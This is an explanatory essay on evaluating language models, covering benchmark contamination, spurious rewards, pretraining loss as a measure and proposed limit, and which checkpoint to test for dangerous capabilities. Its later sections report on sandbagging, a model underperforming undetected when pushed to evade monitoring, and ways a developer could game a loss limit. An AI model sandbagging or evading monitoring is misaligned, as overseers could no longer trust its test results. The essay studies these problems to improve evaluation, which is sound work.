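| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
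| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mathematical ability can't explain completing more than half of the MATH-500 questions exactly. The two AIME rows are also a useful comparison, because the tests are alike except that AIME 2025 appeared after Qwen2.5. However, when 80% of the question was visible, even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025, which it can't have seen. Short endings are sometimes predictable, so the test is more convincing when it hides more of the question.

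Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw only 60% of the question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen got 2% right and Llama 1%. Together with the exact completions, this is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 questions along with their solutions. It doesn't show how much of Qwen's score on the full questions comes from memory, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. The low figure for Minerva also doesn't prove that Qwen never saw that test, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

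### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

The contamination may help explain why, in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score about three-quarters as much as correct ones did. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that much of Qwen's improvement only brought the model back to the score it gets without a chat template. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score in their runs and did little for Llama, but their Llama model was already instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned Qwen hardly improved either, so their results can't show whether Llama's small improvement was due to its model family or its stage of training.

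Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards helped Qwen recall answers it had memorised. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, which no model could have seen. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. The results fit the claim that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. But evaluating a long expression is also a different kind of task from solving a competition problem, so random rewards may have failed because the model knew no better method to switch to, rather than because the problems were new.

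*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in RLVR, describes two other explanations and says the question is still open. One is that random rewards strengthen Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code because of a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. A random reward should raise a response's probability as often as it lowers it. But GRPO limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, often to about 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72, at which point training stops pushing it down. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely.

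The remaining explanation is that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task, whatever their family. Its supporters calculate that the limit's effect is too small to matter, and report gains in models other than Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that random and other spurious rewards helped Llama on two of the reasoning tasks it tested. Llama almost never used code on those tasks, before or after training, so a habit of writing code can't explain its gains.

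*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares training with random rewards to methods that only make a model more confident in what it already does. The paper treats its training data as uncontaminated because the problems don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, because that dataset's training and test problems are so similar.

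A more recent experiment suggests that random rewards can work even when the prompt contains no question the model could remember. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints with coin-toss rewards on prompts with random tokens in place of the problem. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also contained the instruction "Solve the math problem." Two checkpoints trained on identical responses and rewards also changed by different amounts. The instruction seems to have been enough to bring out some mathematical behaviour, which the random updates could then strengthen.

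The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 in training is much stronger than the evidence that this explains its gains from random rewards. Those gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, as we would expect if contamination caused them, but AIME 2025 is also harder, which could explain the same result. Whatever the cause, random rewards can raise Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score, so a higher score after reinforcement learning is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

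The problem extends to other studies that used Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues gave the models many attempts, and Karan and Du used power sampling. Some of the successes in both studies may have been recitation. Karan and Du's programming gains and Yue and colleagues' results on other tests don't depend on MATH-500.

### Comparisons that work without the training data

The safest way to compare two models is to test them as they will be used. A company that needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions can choose the one that scores higher on them, whether the skill came from broad training data or from training on similar questions. The company needs to test on its own questions, because a model's score on a public benchmark may come partly from memorized answers.

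A tester needs stronger evidence to say that one maker's model knows more than another's. If the weights are available, a simple first check is to score the same multiple-choice questions by the answer's letter and by its full text. If one model leads only when scored by letter, the lead probably comes from practice with that format. A lead under both methods is more likely to reflect knowledge, provided that neither model has memorised the test.

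Testing models on new questions can rule out memorisation. The questions should be newer than the release of the weights, since developers' stated cutoff dates may not cover every later stage of training. But new questions in a familiar format still favour models trained on that format. New tests are also often as small as AIME 2025, so a modest lead over another developer's model could easily be due to chance.

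A fair paired test of two versions of one model remains valid when the pretraining data is secret, because both versions share that data. Contamination may still affect the size of the difference, as it may have for Qwen. To show that a training method works in general, researchers should therefore repeat the experiment on another model family, preferably one with public data, such as OLMo.

When downloadable models clearly differ in strength, giving them equal fine-tuning fairly compares how well they adapt to a task. Rankings of similar-sized models change too much between benchmarks for a single result to show which is better in general. Claims that one maker gets more ability from the same compute need more information, because the regression used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues requires each model's size and number of training tokens.

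Makers of closed models often keep both figures secret, along with the base checkpoint. An outsider can then compare only the finished products, ideally on unpublished questions. But sending those questions to a provider can put them into the training data of its next model.

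## Pretraining loss as a measure of the base model

Outsiders can't test the base checkpoint of a closed model, so they depend on what its developer publishes. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by this number and use it to inform shared safety standards. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later.

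Loss avoids several of the problems with scoring answers. A tester computes it from the probabilities a model gives to existing text, so they don't have to choose a prompt or extract an answer. They also don't have to assume that the model was attempting a task, since pretraining taught it to predict text. It is harder to tell what a given loss implies about the things people want models to do.

### OpenAI's figures

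OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of source code from its internal codebase. According to an account of GPT-4.5 by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, OpenAI keeps this code out of the training data to prevent contamination.

The table gives figures from two summaries of Pachocki's essay, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The middle column converts each loss $L$ into $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens.

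| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further "transformative capabilities" (a forecast) |

Pachocki's case for the measure starts from the idea that prediction and compression are the same problem. A program can compress a file with a model's probabilities, using $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token the model gave probability $p$, so better predictions make the file smaller. In his view, most other methods in AI development harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data, so progress on compression should be central to progress in AI generally.

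### What a lower loss means

Loss is an average over many tokens, and very different improvements can lower it by the same amount. Suppose a file of source code has 1,000 tokens. A model can predict ten of them, such as the expected result in a test, only by working out what the program does. If a new model raises the probability of each of those ten from 5% to 95%, the loss falls by $10 \times \ln 19 / 1000$, or about 0.03. Another model might raise the probability of each of 500 easy tokens, such as brackets and repeated variable names, from 90% to 95%. Its loss would also fall by about 0.03, though it would be no better at understanding programs.

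Real improvements probably contain some of each, and a single average doesn't show the proportions or which abilities will appear at a given loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted where capabilities would fall on OpenAI's scale. Developers attached most of the labels in the table after they had seen the models.

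The size of a change in loss is hard to interpret too. Loss can't reach zero, because no model could predict every arbitrary name a programmer chooses. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, then going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same change removes only about a quarter. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so a straight line on the chart need not mean that ability improved steadily, or a bend that it changed suddenly.

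Loss is still useful where task scores give little information. Every token in the test text contributes to it, so it can improve smoothly while a model still fails every problem on a hard benchmark. Snell and colleagues relied on this when they used partly pretrained checkpoints to predict the loss at which accuracy would rise above chance. Loss also distinguishes between models that get nearly full marks on easy tests. Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with perceived real-world performance.

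### The faster fall in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, soon analysed OpenAI's loss values. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows two straight lines fitted to the loss of 13 models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted.

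Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The loss didn't fall steadily during the slow period, which is one reason for caution. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, while a slope of 0.022 a year implies a total fall of only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If the comparison started at GPT-4, the early slope would be close to zero and the ratio could be almost any large number.

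*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argues that the acceleration may have been OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, then combined two years of research progress, and OpenAI could quickly scale up further because it had spare computing power. gw calls this the null hypothesis, without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

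The catch-up account fits the longer record fairly well. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of 0.06 a year, which is much slower than the recent rate. Starting at 0.76, the loss would reach 0.69 in about five months at the recent rate, about 14 months at the four-year average, and more than three years at the old rate. A catch-up can happen only once, so gw's account implies that the fall will slow down.

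A chart of loss against compute would help, and Raschka says he would love to see one. If the newer models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI only used more compute. If they lie below it, the company also found better methods or data.

### Converting loss to bits per byte

A change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Log-perplexity is usually an average per token, and tokenizers differ in how much text they put into each token. Longer tokens generally mean a higher loss per token, because each prediction covers more text. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that two models of identical capacity can have very different losses because of vocabulary size alone.

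The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) describes the result, bits per byte, as very closely related to perplexity. For a text of $N_{\text{tokens}}$ tokens and $N_{\text{bytes}}$ bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \times \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{bytes}}}.$$

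Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats (natural-logarithm units) to bits. An invented example has a file of one million bytes and two models, P and Q. Model P's tokenizer averages 3.2 bytes per token, and model Q's averages 4.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 312,500 | 250,000 |
| Log-perplexity (nats per token) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Total loss (nats) | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.325 |

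Q predicts the file better, even though P has a lower loss per token. Used as a compressor, Q would shrink the file to about 41,000 bytes and P to about 45,000.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens held 3% more text on average, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.94 instead of 0.91. The 0.03 difference is more than a year of progress at the old rate, so an uncorrected switch could have hidden real improvement in 2024 and made the later acceleration look larger.

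A change of tokenizer alone couldn't easily have produced the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. OpenAI would have needed tokens that held about 16% less text, and larger vocabularies normally make tokens hold more.

### Testing on code

Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. He has also objected that developers now train with more focus on code, so a falling loss on code may reflect a changed data mix instead of a better model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on the test task affects benchmark scores in the same way, and keeping the test files out of training doesn't prevent it.

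Perplexity on one kind of text may not carry over to others, so the *PALOMA* benchmark (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models predict text from 546 English and code domains. OpenAI published results for only one source, and Mowshowitz reports that the company admits the held-out dataset is small. This matters less for comparing models on the same files, since an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. But a small sample makes the result depend more on the habits of one company's programmers.

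Open-weight models provide some evidence against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on three data mixes (web text, code and miscellaneous), each made up of three datasets newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models' losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of mix. Correlations between losses on individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

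Ivanov concludes that the choice of code doesn't matter much. That is reasonable for the models he analyzed, but the choice could still matter for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI could have changed its data mix more sharply than the makers of those models did. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 models' losses on recent prose.

### Capability gains that loss misses

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to Techkoll, he objects that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) greatly increased capability while barely changing loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. He cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single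 score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, apparently on the ECI scale. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows that two models can be far apart in what they achieve even though their base checkpoints predict text about equally well. This gap is partly built into the measure. Developers report loss for the base checkpoint, before RL starts, so RL can't change the number. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RL leaves a model's predictions unchanged. Training is also not the only source of the gap, because o3 writes a long chain of thought before it answers and GPT-4o normally doesn't.

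The two measures also changed at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The pretraining loss of the company's models was nearly flat at the time. When the loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend, as METR acknowledged in a research note of 5 December.

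That note offers a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Models can write as much as they need on both capability indices, so a model can score higher by making better use of long reasoning even if its base loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way for a time, and later mainly in loss. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and its researchers present the explanation as a hypothesis.

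Two models whose base checkpoints have the same loss may rank far apart on an index that allows long answers. For example, each might solve 30% of a set of problems when it has to answer at once, but with 50,000 tokens to think, one might reach 35% and the other 70%. If METR's researchers are right, the 2026 break should show up in tests that forbid written reasoning or fix the number of output tokens.

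OpenAI has reported progress that fits this prediction. In the September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that better pretraining was making the company's models much smarter even without written reasoning. The essay gives no scores for this, so it is only weak support. OpenAI has also stated, according to overfeed.news, that chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity. Loss seems to track what a model can work out internally and to miss most of what it gains from written reasoning.

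Even the capability measures don't all agree. Epoch AI found that one of the four it examined, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on these conditions. A broad index may therefore rise smoothly even when progress is faster on some tasks than on others.

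### The Anthropic curve

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. As Techkoll reports, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. One would expect that pattern if OpenAI was catching up. The companies used different datasets, so their losses can't be compared directly to tell who has the better base model.

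Progress also sped up on Anthropic's internal version of ECI, a capability score. A METR investigation, discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), found that progress was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR's investigators thought AI's help with research was probably the main reason the faster pace continued, but the public report omits their evidence.

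nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. This would explain why each company had one doubling at a different time. The loss curve can help only a little here. A clear change in loss would point to pretraining, whereas faster capability gains with an unchanged loss trend would point to RL or longer reasoning. Anthropic's curve, with a mild acceleration, is compatible with some of each, and AI's help with research could have sped up all of them.

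### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve for reasons other than lower loss. He took every reasoning model for which both an ECI score and a base checkpoint were available, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. This left 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He computed the loss of each base checkpoint, normalised it so that tokenizers wouldn't matter, and fitted a linear model that can be written as

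$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct,$$

where $L$ is the base checkpoint's normalised loss, $t$ is the release date of the post-trained model, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants.

The linear model explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Its constant $c$ was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models' base checkpoints have equal loss, the fit predicts that a model released a year later will score 6.9 points higher. Ivanov then estimated that the best open-weight models had improved by 13.3 points a year since reasoning models appeared. The constant is 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

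The 52% may include more than the contribution of post-training, because it covers everything that improved with time and did not lower the loss. For example, a developer could add reasoning traces during mid-training, before post-training begins, and greatly improve the finished model without making web text easier to predict.

The estimate may also be too high if loss on Ivanov's texts is an imperfect measure of pretraining quality. Newer models tend to have better pretraining, so some of that improvement would then look like an effect of release date. Ivanov reports that simple changes to the method made little difference. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one developer, could move the estimate further, but it stayed within the error bars.

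On the other hand, all 19 models in the sample are reasoning models, so the regression leaves out one of the largest gains at fixed loss, the initial step from ordinary chat models to reasoning models. If the scores for GPT-4o and o3 are on the same scale, the 22 points between them equal more than three years of progress at 6.9 points a year. The 52% is thus an estimate for a period when developers were refining reasoning models, and another new method could produce a much larger gain.

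### Loss as the basis for a limit

Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which developers could each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Both men worry about AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same compute and a compute limit would not account for those gains. A METR member quoted by Mowshowitz calls perplexity a much better direction for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right metric.

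Pachocki's two essays together suggest another reason to limit pretraining in particular. OpenAI watches for dangerous behaviour largely by reading its models' written reasoning. In the September essay, Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Loss tracks this ability more closely than an index that allows long answers does, so it might indicate when monitoring needs to improve.

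But a limit on loss would still let developers increase capability by any other means. Lorica reports two concerns from Anthropic's reply. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, and might then make a large jump in capability when the limit was raised.

If Ivanov's estimate carried over to closed models, even a strict cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that it would, especially once a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Developers would presumably move researchers and computing power to those areas, so progress at fixed loss would be faster than in his sample. He also notes that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

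O'Shei makes the more basic objection that a model's compression of a text does not correlate cleanly with autonomy, misuse of tools or other risks. He would base limits on isolated tests of what a model does, including whether it stays within the access it has been given. A loss limit could serve only as an early warning that such tests are due.

Applying one limit to every developer would also require measuring their models on the same text. Other developers can't use OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI published it, the code could end up in everyone's training data. A trusted outside body could keep a secret set of recent texts, run each model on it, and report bits per byte. Mowshowitz thinks it's fine if numbers from different companies can't be compared at first, since the trend in each company's own models matters most. Tracking each company separately would be enough to notice an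 acceleration, but not to apply the same limit to everyone.

Developers who want to stay above a loss limit could try to raise a model's measured loss artificially. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because $-\ln 0$ is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. A smaller change would be harder to notice. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.76 and the limit is 0.80. The developer could take a class of tokens that makes up 1% of the test text and divide their probabilities by about 55. This would add 4 nats to the loss on each of those tokens and raise the average by 0.04, to 0.80. The developer could then restore the probabilities during post-training.

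Flattening all the probabilities would also raise the loss of a well-calibrated model without changing which token it ranks as most likely. An auditor with access to the weights could check for this by sharpening the probabilities again, or by training the model briefly on similar text. If the loss then fell much faster than it does for an unaltered checkpoint of similar ability, the developer would need to explain the difference.

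The simplest way around a limit on loss might be to rename part of the training rather than alter the model's probabilities. The boundary between pretraining and later stages is already blurred, so a developer could stop just above the limit, call the result the base checkpoint, and continue next-token training on code and mathematics under another name. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover the loss of every later checkpoint that still predicts ordinary text, whatever the developer calls the stage that produced it.

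## Which checkpoint to test for dangerous capabilities

Developers who test a model directly for dangerous capabilities, instead of relying on its loss, have to choose which version to test. Released models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making weapons, so they can score near zero on a test of dangerous knowledge even when they have that knowledge. The base checkpoint hasn't had this training, but it may also score low because it doesn't attempt the task. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions like a finished assistant but hasn't been trained to refuse.

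### What each version can get wrong

The best checkpoint to test depends on whether the tester wants to know what an ordinary user can get from the product or what someone who got past the refusals could get from the weights.

| Version | Error it risks | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Too low, because it may not attempt the task | Looking for knowledge that post-training has covered up |
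| Helpful-only version | Too low if it still refuses or comes from an unfinished model; too high as a guide to what ordinary users can get | Estimating what a determined attacker could get |
| Released model | Too low wherever it refuses | Measuring what ordinary users can get |

Safety researchers disagree about whether to include the base checkpoint in these tests. One argument for including it is based on a hypothetical chess program whose trainers reward it for playing close games but punish it for winning. After this training, the program would earn a low rating because it would always lose. But losing narrowly to players of every level would take a lot of skill, and testing the program before this training might reveal that skill.

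One reply is that post-training mostly improves software engineering, mathematics and agency (carrying out long tasks by taking actions), because developers want models to be good at them. The researcher who made this reply predicted that base models would consistently do worse on such tasks than models tuned for capability. METR's tests fit the prediction, since the base version of GPT-4 performed poorly, apparently even with worked examples in the prompt. The prediction is most convincing for agents, because a low success rate at each step makes a long task likely to fail.

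The same researcher accepted that a tuned model might refuse tasks in areas such as bioweapons or cybercrime, or not try hard at them. For those tasks, the researcher recommended testing a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to perform as well as possible without safety restrictions. The chess example supports testing that kind of model more than it supports testing the base checkpoint. If the training improved the program's chess while teaching it to lose, the earlier version would lack the improvement and the later version would not show it. The person who proposed the chess example agreed that a helpful-only model would score higher than a base model, but was uneasy about anyone training one.

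### How to count a refusal

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that scores "can underestimate" a model's capabilities when the model refuses to answer. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. The two figures imply 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or incomplete answers.

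| Treatment of the 16 | Score |
|---|---|
| All wrong | 63.3% |
| Random guesses among four options | 70.0% |
| Left out | 86.4% |
| All correct | 90.0% |

OpenAI's warning threshold for this test is 80%, which is what a panel of experts scores when their most common answer to each question is counted. Astra scores below the threshold in the first two rows and above it in the last two. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes the questions Astra refused from its scores. This assumes Astra would do as well on those questions as on the ones it answered, which may be wrong if it refuses the most specialised ones.

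Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but the score becomes less informative as refusals increase. A model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI says Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. On the other three tests of this kind, the raw and adjusted scores fell on the same side of the threshold, so how refusals were counted didn't change the result.

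### What the developers say they test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for a test version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". By that standard, a version that withheld a full answer to 16 of 60 questions was a poor choice, even though the adjusted score errs on the side of caution. The framework also treats the results of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

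OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra to test for its highest biological risk level, Critical. This version scored lower than the ordinary one on a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.35 versus 0.40), but slightly higher on two other new tests. Both versions fell short of the Critical threshold on all three. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but they are a reason to test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

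Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that "the released model" can be ambiguous. The two products have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. A tester who got a blocked answer from Fable would learn about those safeguards but little about the weights.

Anthropic tests final snapshots of Mythos unless it says otherwise. In its chemical and biological weapons evaluations, however, expert testing and the automated tests for known weapons were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so several of those scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests for novel weapons used the final version. A line in the Mythos card's summary implies that every test used the final snapshot, so readers need the detailed account to see which version produced each score.

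The helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't affect its conclusions. Experts also found that the model made overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as real figures. Anthropic says some of these weaknesses may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model. If so, the expert ratings could understate what the finished model can do.

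Tests of influence campaigns show why a refusal alone is weak evidence about a model's capability. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the fully trained model refused to run such a campaign, while the helpful-only version tried but performed well below the level needed to run one autonomously. Two months later, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and uses simulated targets instead of people.

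Google DeepMind describes its test versions in less detail. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company manages risk "on various checkpoints or versions of a model". The company first assesses what a model could do without mitigations, and it lists safety fine-tuning as a mitigation. Taken literally, that means testing a version without safety fine-tuning. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to "multiple versions" of the model and, for several tests, to "a similar earlier version". Those phrases don't specify whether any version lacked the training to refuse, so readers can't use them to judge how far refusals lowered the scores.

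Testing a helpful-only version doesn't solve the problem of sandbagging, where a model answers badly on purpose. To look for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only snapshot, for sandbagging or refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on those tests, objects that this check relies on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning at least some of the time. OpenAI's results for Astra add to this concern, because the model could underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

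### Fine-tuning an open-weight model before testing it

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier safety tests of open-weight models because "they study the released version of the model", even though attackers can fine-tune it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the team tested a near-final version, a version that almost never refused requests, and versions trained further in biology or cybersecurity.

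On one biology test with long written answers, the near-final model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human experts, so the zero was not evidence that it lacked the knowledge. Refusals were not a major problem on the team's other biology tests, which mostly ask harmless-looking questions. On those tests, the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

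Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement during training partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater skill in biology. Their version without refusals helps separate the two effects. Its lead over the near-final model shows how much capability refusals had hidden, and any further gain in the biology-trained version includes skill learned from the extra training.

In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned versions were weaker overall than o3, an older OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High risk level. In SecureBio's tests, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI concluded from these tests that the fine-tuned versions fell short of the High level.

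The study assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, which makes it a much harder test than prompting the released model. Its comparison with other open-weight models is less fair because the team didn't fine-tune them. Training started from a nearly finished model instead of a base checkpoint, which was sensible because an attacker would start from the weights that OpenAI published.

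Removing the effect of refusals can also make comparisons between models more reliable. The pretraining data for gpt-oss contained about half as much biology text as the data for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had made gpt-oss weaker at biology by comparing versions of both models that they had trained in the same way not to refuse. The two did about equally well. Had the team compared the ordinary versions, they could have mistaken a difference in refusal rates for a difference in knowledge.

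### Base checkpoints refuse too

Base checkpoints also refuse some requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, an informal study of several small open models, found that base versions refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Chat versions refused 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base checkpoint already had. LLaMA 1 7B did not fit that pattern.

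Newer base models could have picked up refusals from ChatGPT's answers on the web or from instruction data in mid-training. Neither source can explain Pythia 12B's refusals, because its training text, a public collection called the Pile, is older than ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. It refused all of them, often clumsily, when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite. Refusing a harmful request is a likely continuation of a document about a polite assistant.

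Presenting a question as a conversation with a helpful assistant can make a base checkpoint more likely to attempt it, but can also make it more likely to refuse. Testers can avoid the assistant character by using a few-shot prompt of solved exam questions, or avoid written replies altogether by comparing answer probabilities. Both methods suit tests of knowledge better than long practical tasks.

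The study also suggests that leaving out the safety stage of post-training isn't enough to produce a model that never refuses. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Claude sometimes refused, and refusals learned in pretraining might be one reason. However, Anthropic doesn't give a cause, and Claude is very different from Pythia.

### What outside evaluators lose without base weights

Some developers give outside evaluators more than the released product. Anthropic says it lets them test versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. It also turned off its production filters for the capability tests. Google gave its outside testers an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro that it considered similar to the final one. None of these arrangements, as described, includes the base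 weights.

Suppose a helpful-only version scores 30% on a test of dangerous knowledge. The score could be low because pretraining taught the model little about the subject, because post-training suppressed what it had learned, or because the developer made the helpful-only version poorly. If the base checkpoint scored 60% on the same questions with a few-shot prompt, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the helpful-only score understated the model's capability. If the base checkpoint also scored 30%, the evaluator would learn much less, because base checkpoints can score low for many reasons besides a lack of knowledge.

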